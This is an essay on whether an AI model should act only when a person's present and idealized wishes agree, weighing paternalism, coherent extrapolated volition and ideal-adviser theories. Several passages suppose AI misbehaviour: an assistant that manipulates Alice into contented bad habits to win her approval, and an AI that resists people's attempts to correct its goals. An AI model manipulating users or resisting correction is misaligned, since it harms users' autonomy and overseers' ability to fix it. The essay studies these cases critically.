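# Requiring agreement between present and idealized preferences before an AI acts

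## Present wishes, idealized wishes and the rule that requires both

People want different things at different moments, and they often want things they would turn down if they knew more or had longer to think. A present wish is what someone wants now, as their words, requests or choices show. An idealized wish is what the same person would want under better conditions, such as full information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. The agreement rule is one way to decide which wishes an AI should serve when it acts for someone. Under this rule, the AI acts only if the person's present and idealized wishes both favour the action over the default, which is whatever happens if the AI does not act.

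Few authors defend the rule in this pure form. The most similar ideas come from welfare economics and the theory of AI systems that change what their users want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

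Alice has three wishes, although this looks like a conflict between a prudent one and a weak one. Her earlier wish was for an assistant that refuses. Her present wish is for fast food tonight. Her idealized wish is whatever she would want if she knew the medical facts and had thought the matter over calmly, and nobody yet knows what that is. It may well match the earlier wish. But if her latest blood tests are good and months of strict abstention have made her miserable, a well-informed Alice might be glad of a burger. Or she might want the burger tonight and the refusals to resume tomorrow, which differs from both of the things she has asked for.

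Treating the earlier wish as the idealized one requires an argument, as the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Suppose someone prefers one option when choosing in advance and the other when the moment comes. Some people trust the advance choice because they think distance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others trust the later choice because they think people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualize it from afar. We can't tell which of them is right from the pattern of choices.

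### The forms a present wish takes

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI could follow, three of which are present wishes: instructions, intentions and revealed preferences. An instruction is the literal request. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. An intention is what the person meant by the request. If Alice says "order fast food", forty burgers would satisfy her instruction, but she presumably meant dinner for one.

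*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, divides intentions more finely. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to pick from. A request usually also has a final goal behind it. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work. Users also have background standards they would never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.

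A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, whatever they say. Inferring a wish from behaviour requires an assumption about how wants lead to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality. Under this assumption, the probability that a person makes a choice c is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c to the person and β measures how reliably they pick the best option. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time.

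Even with such a model, a person's behaviour isn't enough to establish what they want. Gabriel points out that many sets of preferences would make the same conduct optimal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that observed choices fit even the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. If Alice has ordered fast food on each of the last six Fridays, she may love it, or she may be too tired to cook on Fridays.

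What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often mentioned quality and personalization when they reflected on where they wanted AI help with email, but neither concern predicted which emails they preferred help with. One plausible reason is that wanting to avoid mental effort sounds less professional than caring about quality.

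A person can have several present wishes at once. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (longer commitments about who one is) and values. A person has all four at the same time, and they can conflict. Alice can crave a burger while wanting to be someone who keeps her resolutions. Some apparent conflicts between her present wishes and those of a better-informed Alice are therefore conflicts among things she wants now. Anyone who applies the agreement rule has to decide which layer counts as the present wish. For Alice, the natural choice is her latest request, taken as she means it.

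### What goes into an idealized wish

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI follow what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown together further. The essay illustrates the ingredients of this idealization one by one. The simplest is information. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. The diamond is actually in box B, and Fred would ask for box B if he knew this.

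Idealized wishes also reflect more reasoning and time. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, still want the banana but see and prefer a much simpler way to reach it.

Idealized wishes also depend on the person one wishes to be, which can change the goal itself. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill and hopes to reduce in himself. If he did, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of what Fred really wants, even though Fred has decided on it. He adds that the imagined growth has to include other people, since nobody develops in isolation.

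*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) gives an overlapping list of typical conditions: rational reflection, full information, enough time and the absence of pressure. The conditions in the two lists may not all favour the same choice. For Alice, more information (the good blood tests) might favour the burger, while the person she wishes to be might still want the assistant to refuse.

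Idealized wishes also differ in how far they are from the actual person. Yudkowsky calls the distance short when the person would readily agree on hearing the explanation, medium when agreement would take extended education and argument, and long when the person would find the result incomprehensible. The distance is short if Alice would want a different restaurant because the one she chose closed an hour ago, and at least medium if she would give up restaurants altogether after ten years of moral philosophy.

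A person's idealized wish can differ from what is good for them. Gabriel lists "informed preferences" (what a person would want if they were rational and informed) separately from interests, because information and good reasoning about means do not change a person's ends. If Alice knows every risk and still prefers burgers to ten extra years of life, her idealized wish is for burgers. Some philosophers hold that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. This view narrows the gap between idealized wishes and interests, but its supporters disagree about which ends reason requires.

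The choice of conditions is itself a matter of preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* argues that requiring calm and full information already expresses a preference about which of one's wishes should take priority, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. This seems right to me as far as the definition goes, because "Alice's idealized wish" has no definite content until someone has said which conditions to imagine.

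### Endorsement given and endorsement predicted

Reflective endorsement is approval that a person gives, or would give, after thinking something over. Showing that a person gave this approval requires different evidence from showing that they would give it.

Some systems ask people to do the reflecting themselves. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model leads users through a dialogue in which they work out and state their values, and those statements guide an AI agent's actions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends collecting judgments twice, once at the moment of use and again after the consequences are visible. In both designs a real person gives the answer, and anyone who doubts it can ask again.

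Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement using the person's preferences at the end of the period. In their model, a course of events τ passes if D(τ; θ) ≤ ε, where θ represents those preferences, D measures how dissatisfied the person then is with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. This approval comes too late to authorize the action, so an assistant deciding whether to order Alice's meal can only forecast it.

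A later self may also approve for bad reasons. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant whose training rewarded her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She endorses this outcome, though it might have horrified her when she first asked for help. Her later approval is real, but it is poor evidence of what she would have wanted if she had known the facts.

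A prediction about a hypothetical self is even harder to check, because that self may never exist. *Claude's Constitution* relies on such predictions when it accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Often an AI can instead give the person the missing information and find out what they want. Yudkowsky lists opening the boxes and letting Fred look as one option for helping him. Once Fred has looked, his idealized wish about the boxes has become his present one. Alice's assistant could likewise remind her of her earlier request, show her the test results and ask whether she still wants the meal.

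Yudkowsky writes that "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should normally stop a human helper, because people extrapolate each other's wishes badly and are too fond of meddling. He declines to apply that precaution to a vastly more powerful AI.

### The rule and its four cases

Write a for an action and d for the default. Let P be the person's present ranking of the options and I the idealized ranking, with a higher number for a higher place. The AI may do a only if

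**P(a) ≥ P(d) and I(a) ≥ I(d), and at least one of the two inequalities is strict.**

The numbers only rank the options, so a strong desire on one side cannot outweigh a mild objection on the other. An objection based on either wish is enough to veto an action, but indifference is not. If Alice does not care which pharmacy fills her prescription, but would prefer the cheaper one if she were better informed, the assistant may use the cheaper one.

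Three rival rules use present and idealized wishes differently. The first has the AI follow present wishes alone. The second has it follow idealized wishes alone, even if the person currently objects. The third requires the two wishes to agree only for some actions, such as grave or irreversible ones, and otherwise has the AI follow the present wish. In the table, "yes" means that the action ranks above the default according to that wish, and "no" means that it ranks below.

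| Present wish | Idealized wish | Agreement rule | Present wishes alone | Idealized wishes alone | Agreement for some actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | act | act | act | act |
| yes | no | default | act | default | act, unless this kind of action needs agreement |
| no | yes | default | default | act | default |
| no | no | default | default | default | default |

Alice's case can fall in any of the four rows. If her tests are good and a calm, informed Alice would want the burger too, every rule lets the assistant order it. If the tests show the meal is dangerous for her and she would refuse it on reflection, the agreement rule blocks the order, but an assistant that follows present wishes alone places it. If Alice has told the assistant not to book a dietitian but would want the appointment on reflection, only an assistant that follows idealized wishes alone books it.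 No rule lets the assistant add a second burger that she wants neither now nor on reflection.

Leaving ties aside, the agreement rule never permits an action that either single-wish rule forbids. Its supporters and critics therefore have to argue about actions that only one of those rules permits, such as getting Alice the burger she would regret or booking the appointment she is refusing.

Existing guidance for AI assistants tends to be looser than any of these rules. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to balance a user's immediate desires against the user's autonomy and long-term wellbeing, so neither side has a fixed veto. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how to balance short-term wishes and long-term wellbeing as one of the most important open questions in assistant design.

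The agreement rule's formula is familiar in economics. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a test called multi-self Pareto dominance, which treats one person choosing under different conditions as several selves. One option weakly dominates another if every self ranks it at least as high and some self ranks it higher. In the agreement rule, the two selves are present Alice and idealized Alice. However, economists use the test to judge whether a change makes someone better off, not to limit what an agent may do. Bernheim and Rangel also base their framework on choices, which idealized Alice has never made.

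In AI research, Carroll and colleagues propose a similar requirement called "unambiguous desirability", under which the AI's conduct must be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could actually come to have. Unlike the agreement rule, their version doesn't let the preferences of an idealized self block an action if the person could never become that self.

Under the agreement rule, Alice's earlier request counts only as evidence of what she would want on reflection, so it can't block an action by itself. The evidence may be weak if she made the request in a fright after a bad diagnosis. Someone who thinks the request should bind her could add it to the formula as a third ranking, or argue that she gave it authority over her later self when she made it. People try to give their wishes this authority when they sign an advance directive, a statement made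 while competent about how others should treat them later.

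## Following present wishes alone, or idealized wishes alone

Suppose Alice's assistant has shown her the test results and told her that the takeaway would harm her, and she wants it anyway. If she would skip the meal were she calm and well informed, following only her present wishes and following only her idealized wishes lead to opposite actions. The arguments for obeying her come mostly from political philosophy, where people used them against rulers and reformers who claimed to know what others really wanted. The arguments for overruling her are based on theories of well-being and the observation that people often want things that do them no good.

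### Authority over one's own life

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political theorist Isaiah Berlin discusses two defences of a person's right to make mistakes. John Stuart Mill held that the mistakes people make when they ignore advice do far less harm than letting others decide what is good for them and force it on them. Immanuel Kant called paternalism "the greatest despotism imaginable".

Mill argued for freedom partly by predicting that people find more truths and develop more original characters when nobody interferes with them. Berlin thinks this prediction may be false, since integrity and fierce individualism have often grown under Calvinist discipline in Scotland and New England, and in armies. If freedom mattered only for its results, an AI would do nothing wrong by overruling people when that got better results.

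Kant's defence, as Berlin reconstructs it, is that things have value because people freely choose them as ends, so no value can rank above the people who choose them. This defence doesn't depend on results. Someone who forces Alice to eat well sacrifices her to another person's wish that she be healthy, which is less important than she is. Berlin applies the same reasoning to lies and manipulation, which use a person for ends that somebody else picked, even when she benefits. This matters for AI assistants because they rarely need force. Alice's assistant could change what she eats by leaving burger restaurants out of the search results.

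A defender of idealized wishes can answer that if the assistant acts on what Alice herself would want with better information, it isn't imposing anyone else's wish on her. Berlin describes how this answer has gone wrong in politics. It starts from the ordinary experience of mastering an impulse. Philosophers describe this as a higher self, which reasons and plans, defeating a lower self that merely craves. Some then identify the higher self with a larger body such as a church or a state, whose will its members supposedly share whether or not they know it. A ruler who accepts this can "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and oppress people on behalf of their "real" selves. For Berlin, the central mistake is treating what someone would choose if they were different as what they do choose, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation".

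Berlin grants that coercing a person for his own good is sometimes justifiable and may even enlarge his freedom. He objects to the further claim that the person has secretly agreed to it. A doctor who restrains a delirious patient can admit to overriding him, and then others can ask whether she had good enough reason. If she says instead that his real self consented, she denies that there was any override to justify. Designers who describe an AI's conduct as "what users really want" risk removing the same chance to ask whether overriding users was justified.

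Yudkowsky shares some of this suspicion, although he wrote the best-known proposal for an AI that follows idealized wishes. Between humans, he thinks Fred's "I still disagree" should settle the matter, except in cases such as parents and children, and he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protested. But he takes this precaution because humans predict badly and like to meddle, and an AI might do neither. Kant's objection would still apply to such an AI, because it concerns who has the right to decide, however well the AI predicts. Much of the dispute over whether to follow present or idealized wishes is about whether the problem with overriding people is that it usually goes badly or that nobody has the authority to do it.

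### Obedience with good information

Yudkowsky argues against plain obedience by imagining a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him such a genie and shooting him.

Defenders of present wishes can reply that the genie is an unusually bad adviser, or Fred an unusually bad listener. *On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a short online post, describes a more attractive version of their rule. The AI supplies accurate facts, valid inferences and the best plan for reaching the user's goals, but only the user sets those goals. If the user accepts the reasoning behind the plan, they follow it because it serves their own values. The post contrasts this with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI may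 override what people currently want.

Good information resolves many conflicts between present and idealized wishes before the AI has to choose between them, as with Fred and the boxes. Conflicts remain when someone hears the facts and isn't moved, or won't hear them. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. An AI that follows present wishes alone gives this Fred box A. Defenders of this approach have to accept that deferring to Fred can leave him indignant, which seems tolerable when he loses a diamond and much less so when his wish is lethal.

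The post makes two further commitments that are hard to keep. Its author wants discussions about values to be symmetric, so that the person and the AI are about equally likely to change their minds. An AI that argues far better than any human might have to hold back good arguments to achieve this. The author also allows that manipulation might be justified against someone with extremely dangerous values, but treats this as a deliberate departure from alignment. A commenter replied that once AI advisers look ahead and stop people from jeopardizing each other's freedom, the result is close to coherent extrapolated volition after all. That reply goes too far, because stopping Fred from killing Steve protects Steve and requires no theory about what Fred would want on reflection. A present-wish rule can include limits that protect other people and still let Fred decide about his own life.

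### Theories of the ideal adviser

The case for following idealized wishes alone starts with examples in which people can be worse off for getting what they want, or better off for getting something they don't want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing that it is water. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. He also imagines never having tasted pineapple and having no desire to, although he would love it.

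Many philosophers have concluded that a person's good depends on what they would want if they were well informed. Henry Sidgwick explored this idea in the nineteenth century, and Sobel's list of later supporters includes John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Richard Brandt. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant facts.

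The simplest version of the idealized view relies on what a person's fully informed self would want for itself, so it overlooks needs that only the actual person has. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the showtimes, but their fully informed self has no wish to do so because it already knows them.

Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), instead asks what a person's informed self would advise. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person A who has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Something is good for A, roughly, if it satisfies a desire that A+ would want A to have if A+ were about to step into A's actual situation.

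Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help, and he would want Lonnie to drink them. In Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, including his tastes and what his body needs, and not because Lonnie-Plus approves of them. The same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would recommend. Railton warns that giving someone so much knowledge might change their psychology, which would disturb what the method is meant to measure.

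Michael Smith required still more of the adviser in *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) restates his view that an outcome is desirable if people would want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. They must not be ignorant or mistaken about how to get what they want, and their desires must fit together in a general and unified set. Smith added that everyone who met these conditions would have to arrive at the same basic desires. Otherwise, what is desirable would vary from person to person, and morality wouldn't be objective.

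Smith no longer thinks his original argument works, although he still defends a similar theory of value on other grounds. His change of mind matters for anyone who hopes reflection makes people good. If ideally informed and coherent people needn't agree, a cruel person may still be cruel after idealization, and an AI that followed his idealized wish would help him do harm more effectively.

### Why idealize?

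Defenders of present wishes have found unexpected support in David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005), which attacks the foundations of theories that rely on idealized wishes. Enoch's argument, which Sobel sets out in order to answer it, uses the example of a watch. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, and the watch may be getting it wrong. But if whatever the watch showed became the correct time, every reading would be right, and a new battery couldn't improve it.

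According to the theories Enoch attacks, desires are like this second watch: they make things good for a person rather than merely detecting what is already good. So why should anyone give Alice more information before consulting her desires? If the answer is that better-informed desires are more reliable guides to her good, then her good must exist independently of her desires, which contradicts the theories' main claim.

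Enoch also considers the defence that idealized desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones. He agrees that they do, but argues that this can't be the whole justification, because one could construct any number of theories with plausible verdicts. Another defence is that people already try to imagine an option more fully before they decide whether it is good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his objection doesn't apply to a theory that openly proposes to revise how people think about value.

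Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture isn't really a desire for the thing itself. The person who reaches for the bleach wants what they falsely imagine is in the glass. Accurate information gives them desires that respond to the options as they are. This explains why a theory based on desires would favour informed ones, without assuming a prior standard of what is good.

Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The testers vary the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between them, and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They can run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards a particular flavour. Each ice cream already tastes a certain way, and the test lets the person's preference respond to that taste. Sobel wants idealization to provide what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of how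 each option would turn out, including how it would feel. He also thinks informed desires need not seem alien, since travellers happily ask locals which restaurants are good, expecting the answer to change what they want.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replies to Sobel by pressing the same complaint about philosophers who favour some of our responses over others. Dorsey has since argued that desire-based theories do call for idealization, but that most of their defenders have misunderstood its role.

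Sobel's reply seems strong enough for the cases of the pineapple, the bleach and the boxes, where the person is mistaken about what they are choosing. It helps less with more ambitious kinds of idealization. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, he may know exactly what the killing would be like. Removing the hatred would change what Fred cares about but not his understanding of the act. We would need another reason to follow the calmer Fred's wishes, such as his own wish to be free of hatred.

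Enoch doesn't defend present wishes either, because he thinks theories based on actual desires give hopelessly wrong answers about what is good for people. Even if Sobel is right that informed desires settle what is good for Alice, whether her assistant may act on them over her objection is a separate question, and Berlin's distinction applies to it.

### From good advice to overriding someone

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe tries to justify some of these overrides by asking whose standard the person has failed to meet. A physician who overrides a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion because society considers the belief mistaken is imposing an outside standard.

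Ben-Moshe contrasts this with the case of Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old father of three. A riding accident has left him paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse, believing that the trauma has cut Mr. R. off from the values he has long lived by.

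If the intern is right, Mr. R. is failing to meet his own standard. Ben-Moshe argues that this makes the refusal easier to justify, and easier still if Mr. R. could come to accept it by deliberating from his current views, rather than through a blow to the head or some other non-rational conversion. This is a serious answer to Berlin, because an idealized self that the person could reach by thinking isn't an invention of whoever is in charge.

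But Ben-Moshe sets conditions. The doctors should leave Mr. R.'s ability to think intact, so they may delay disconnecting the ventilator but presumably shouldn't deceive him about his prognosis. They should keep explaining why they believe he could change his mind to others who can hold them to account. If he has worked through the shock over a long period and still wants to die, they should concede that this may be what he really wants. Ben-Moshe therefore defends overriding a present wish for a time, with Mr. R.'s own considered answer prevailing in the end, which is much less than following idealized wishes alone.

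### The diamond and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal has no such time limit. He builds up to it from an example in which Fred asks for box A, but a helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists six options. The helper could let Fred look, advise him to ask for the other box, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly and learn from it. Secretly moving the diamond satisfies both Fred's present and idealized wishes about it, since he gets the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted. But it also leaves him believing that he guessed right, a deception to which Kant would object.

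Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what is wrong with handing Fred box A: Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen differently, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. These accounts give the same answer here, but in other cases they could differ. A drug could take away Fred's disappointment, and a persuasive companion could talk him out of his regret, without either of them giving him a diamond. The last account avoids this problem because it concerns what Fred would have chosen had he known the facts.

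A comment under crazy88's post explains how an AI might work this out for the person with the bleach. The AI first builds an accurate model of the person's choices, C(V, B), where C is the choice, V is what the person ultimately values and B is what they believe. With the person's own beliefs, the model predicts that they drink the bleach. The AI then replaces B with its own, more accurate beliefs, B*, and C(V, B*) predicts that they drink water. The comment adds that real decision-making is far messier. A model that predicted a person perfectly might not divide neatly into values and beliefs.

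Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea from facts to the other parts of Yudkowsky's idealization, such as character, and from one person to everybody. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree well enough, and it would extrapolate those wishes the way people would want. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. Where the AI can't predict what humanity would decide, it should leave the options open.

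Yudkowsky intends CEV as a starting procedure. He wants it to determine what kind of system humanity would want to live with, which might be a different AI or none at all. He starts this way because he distrusts programmers, himself included. If they wrote down their favourite moral principles, the AI would preserve every mistake and omission. People have hundreds of drives and values, so a list of ten would leave out most of them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) likewise recommend theories of idealized preference for machine ethics because human values are complex and hard to specify.

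He also wants the AI to anticipate moral growth. Americans once treated slavery as normal, and people today may be doing something that their descendants will consider a crime. He gives keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school as possible examples. An AI that served only present wishes would keep helping with such practices until people changed their minds on their own.

CEV has some of the same problems as ideal-adviser theories. crazy88's post reviews several that Sobel raised in 1994. To judge every life the person might lead, the ideal adviser may have to experience each one, perhaps with induced amnesia in between, which could drive them mad. The adviser might also see the actual person's limited life much as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. An AI that followed idealized wishes alone would then have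 a reason to let the person die, or even to kill them.

The post's main defence is that CEV is less ambitious than a theory of value. A theory of value has to be right in every case, while a method for finding out what people want can be useful if it is approximately right. The post suggests simulating many versions of a person and having them vote, which avoids the need for amnesia, but acknowledges that the "better off dead" objection may still apply.

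The defence works better for a tool whose users can reject its answers, because an approximate method is safer when somebody can notice a bad result and stop it. The obvious person to notice is the one it affects. Under CEV, people's present wishes have some weight in the extrapolation, but Yudkowsky says they can be overridden if people's future selves would look back in horror. He describes the safeguard as "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." The AI therefore decides how much present protest counts as evidence, although Yudkowsky wants it to be much more cautious about making things happen than about preventing them.

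### When the present wish is corrupt

A person who objects may simply be mistaken, but their wishes may also come from influences they would reject if they recognized them. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health produced such a wish, and an AI that follows present wishes alone would keep acting on it.

Dai argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that this can happen even when the AI is "aligned" and nobody intends it. Machine-learning systems tend to fail in situations very different from their training, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to hold up better. An AI that does what people ask might give them so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar circumstances, that their moral development couldn't keep up.

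Some influence may have corrupted people's present wishes, and asking more people wouldn't fix this, because the same influence might have corrupted all of them in the same direction. One response is to have the AI aim at what people would want if they could reflect in safe and familiar surroundings, with nobody manipulating them. The AI would still learn from actual people, but it would treat their present wishes as evidence of what they would want under those conditions. If the two differed, it would follow the idealized wish.

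This is probably the best reason to give idealized wishes the final say, because it explains why a person's sincere "no" might deserve little weight. But it has the uncomfortable implication that the AI would have to resist people who tried to change its goals, since the attempt might itself be a symptom of corruption. If the AI had misjudged their idealized wishes, it would then be resisting correction. Reflection can also be worse than instinct, as when an ideologue reasons his way into a cruelty that his initial disgust would have prevented. The argument shows that present wishes can be unreliable, but it supports following idealized wishes alone only if the AI's estimate of them is more reliable, and a person whose judgment may be corrupt is in a poor position to check that.

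### Should the past have a veto?

Yudkowsky considers letting programmers look at the future that CEV would bring about before they set it irrevocably in motion, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look on their behalf. If the future horrified them, they could call it off. He asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?"

Yudkowsky imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might rejoice that slavery had ended, while others would be appalled that federal law had forced the change on every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He expects that even if things go well, something in the distant future will horrify us too, "because things will get better".

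If Americans of 1800 had vetoed what they saw, they would have blocked changes that most people now regard as among the country's greatest moral achievements. We could make the same mistake. If so, a rule that always lets present wishes block an action would protect our worst errors along with our rights, and we couldn't tell the two apart by what horrifies us.

Yudkowsky says that both looking and not looking are serious proposals, and that he doesn't intend to trust any design blindly. His list of things that might shock us shows why, since it includes both the abolition of private property, which some people already favour, and the legalization of rape, which would be a catastrophe. Horror at the future is weak evidence that the future is bad and no evidence that it is good, because a corrupted society would horrify us just as an improved one would.

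The example also depends on who holds the veto. Enslaved people in 1800 had present wishes too, and they already wanted to be free without any idealization. Many of the Americans whom Yudkowsky imagines recoiling would object to how other people lived and whom they married. Giving each person a veto over what happens to their own life wouldn't have let slaveholders keep slaves. The past-veto argument is therefore strongest against giving whole populations a veto over a shared future, the situation CEV addresses, and has less force against Alice's veto over her own dinner.

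Defenders of present wishes have a further reply, which is to seek consent gradually. Nobody asked Americans in 1800 to accept the year 2000 in one step. Let x₀ be the world as it is, xₙ the distant future, and Pₜ the ranking that people hold when they have reached stage t on the way. The horror of 1800 amounts to

**P₀(xₙ) < P₀(x₀).**

Gradual consent requires only that, at every stage,

**Pₜ(xₜ₊₁) ≥ Pₜ(xₜ).**

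Both can be true at once because people's rankings change along the way. Each generation can accept the next step, even if the steps eventually lead to a world that the last generation welcomes but the first would have rejected.

Parts of Yudkowsky's essay point in this direction. His medium-distance wishes are ones that people would come to share through education, which they can actually undergo. He also expects direct voting to slowly replace CEV as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their idealized wishes. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill favours a middle path in which AI systems could help users reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral view. If that works, people's present wishes change through their own thinking, and the AI needn't act on wishes they don't yet hold.

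Gradual consent has two weaknesses. First, manipulation can satisfy the same inequality. Alice's soothing assistant could lead her from good habits to bad ones through steps she accepted each time, so people have to take each step with accurate information and without pressure. Second, waiting for consent can delay change. Slaveholders in the American South didn't consent to abolition, gradually or otherwise, and it took a war to free the people they held. When a practice harms others, its victims keep suffering while the people who benefit from it are given time to agree to change. The reply is much stronger when the people who must consent are also the ones harmed by waiting, as Alice is when she puts off seeing a dietitian.

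An AI that follows present wishes alone will sometimes carry out a request that the person would have wanted it to refuse if they had known more. It may hand over the empty box or satisfy a craving that somebody else planted, and it won't book the appointment that Alice refuses out of ignorance. An AI that follows idealized wishes alone will sometimes book the appointment over her refusal, or withhold a meal she has good reason to enjoy, because it has predicted a wish that she doesn't currently have. If the prediction is wrong, she can't stop the AI just by saying so.

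## The case for requiring both

A rule based only on Alice's present preference, or only on her idealized one, leaves one kind of mistake unchecked. A harmful action gets past the agreement rule only if Alice mistakenly wants it and the assistant mistakenly predicts that she would still want it after thinking it over.

### Two checks on each action

Suppose an assistant could do 100 things for someone, of which 70 would turn out well and 30 badly. The person currently wants 90% of the good actions and 20% of the bad ones, and the assistant's estimate of their idealized preferences is just as accurate. An assistant that consults only one of these performs 63 good actions and 6 bad ones. If their errors are independent, both favour 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the good actions and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the bad ones, so requiring agreement allows 56.7 good actions and 1.2 bad ones on average. The share of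 the assistant's actions that are bad falls from about one in 12 to about one in 48.

Most of this gain depends on the two checks being independent. If they always give the same verdict, the second adds nothing. Between these extremes, the chance that both favour a bad action is q² + ρq(1 − q), where q is the chance that each check favours it (here 0.2) and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. The same formula works for good actions, with q = 0.9.

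| What the AI requires | Good actions allowed, of 70 | Bad actions allowed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from one wish | 63 | 6 |
| Approval from both, independent errors | 56.7 | 1.2 |
| Approval from both, ρ = 0.5 | 59.9 | 3.6 |
| Approval from both, ρ = 1 | 63 | 6 |
| Approval from either, independent errors | 69.3 | 10.8 |

Even when the two checks are fully independent, the second blocks 6.3 good actions while preventing 4.8 bad ones. It is therefore worth having only if a typical bad action does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a typical good action does good. That is plausible when the assistant is moving someone's savings, but less so when it is suggesting a recipe. The threshold rises as more of the assistant's options are good. If 95 of the 100 actions were good, the second check would block 8.6 good actions to prevent 0.8 bad ones, and a bad action would have to be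 more than ten times as harmful as a good one is helpful.

The errors in Alice's present wishes and in the assistant's predictions of what she would want on reflection are likely to be somewhat independent, because they have different causes. Her wishes go wrong because of cravings, tiredness and things she hasn't read, while the predictions go wrong because the assistant has a poor model of her. But an assistant that learns what she would want on reflection by watching what she orders on Fridays will copy her Friday mistakes into its predictions. If the laboratory mixed up her blood tests, she and the assistant will both rely on the wrong results. And if the assistant talks her into agreeing with its prediction, her agreement is no longer a separate check.

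Shared false beliefs may be worse than the table suggests, because the correlation between the two checks' mistakes can differ for good and bad actions. If the checks make the same mistakes about bad actions but separate mistakes about good ones, the agreement rule blocks 6.3 good actions and still allows all 6 bad ones.

### Who has approved

The calculation treats Alice's wish as evidence, useful because it is often right, but her approval also matters as permission. If the assistant books the dietitian because it predicts that a better-informed Alice would agree, the actual Alice can complain that it didn't ask her, or that it asked and ignored her answer. The assistant has only the approval it predicted from a hypothetical Alice. If it orders the takeaway while knowing that she has misread her test results, she can later complain that it used her mistake as permission. Under the agreement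 rule, she has neither complaint about anything the assistant does, provided that its prediction is right.

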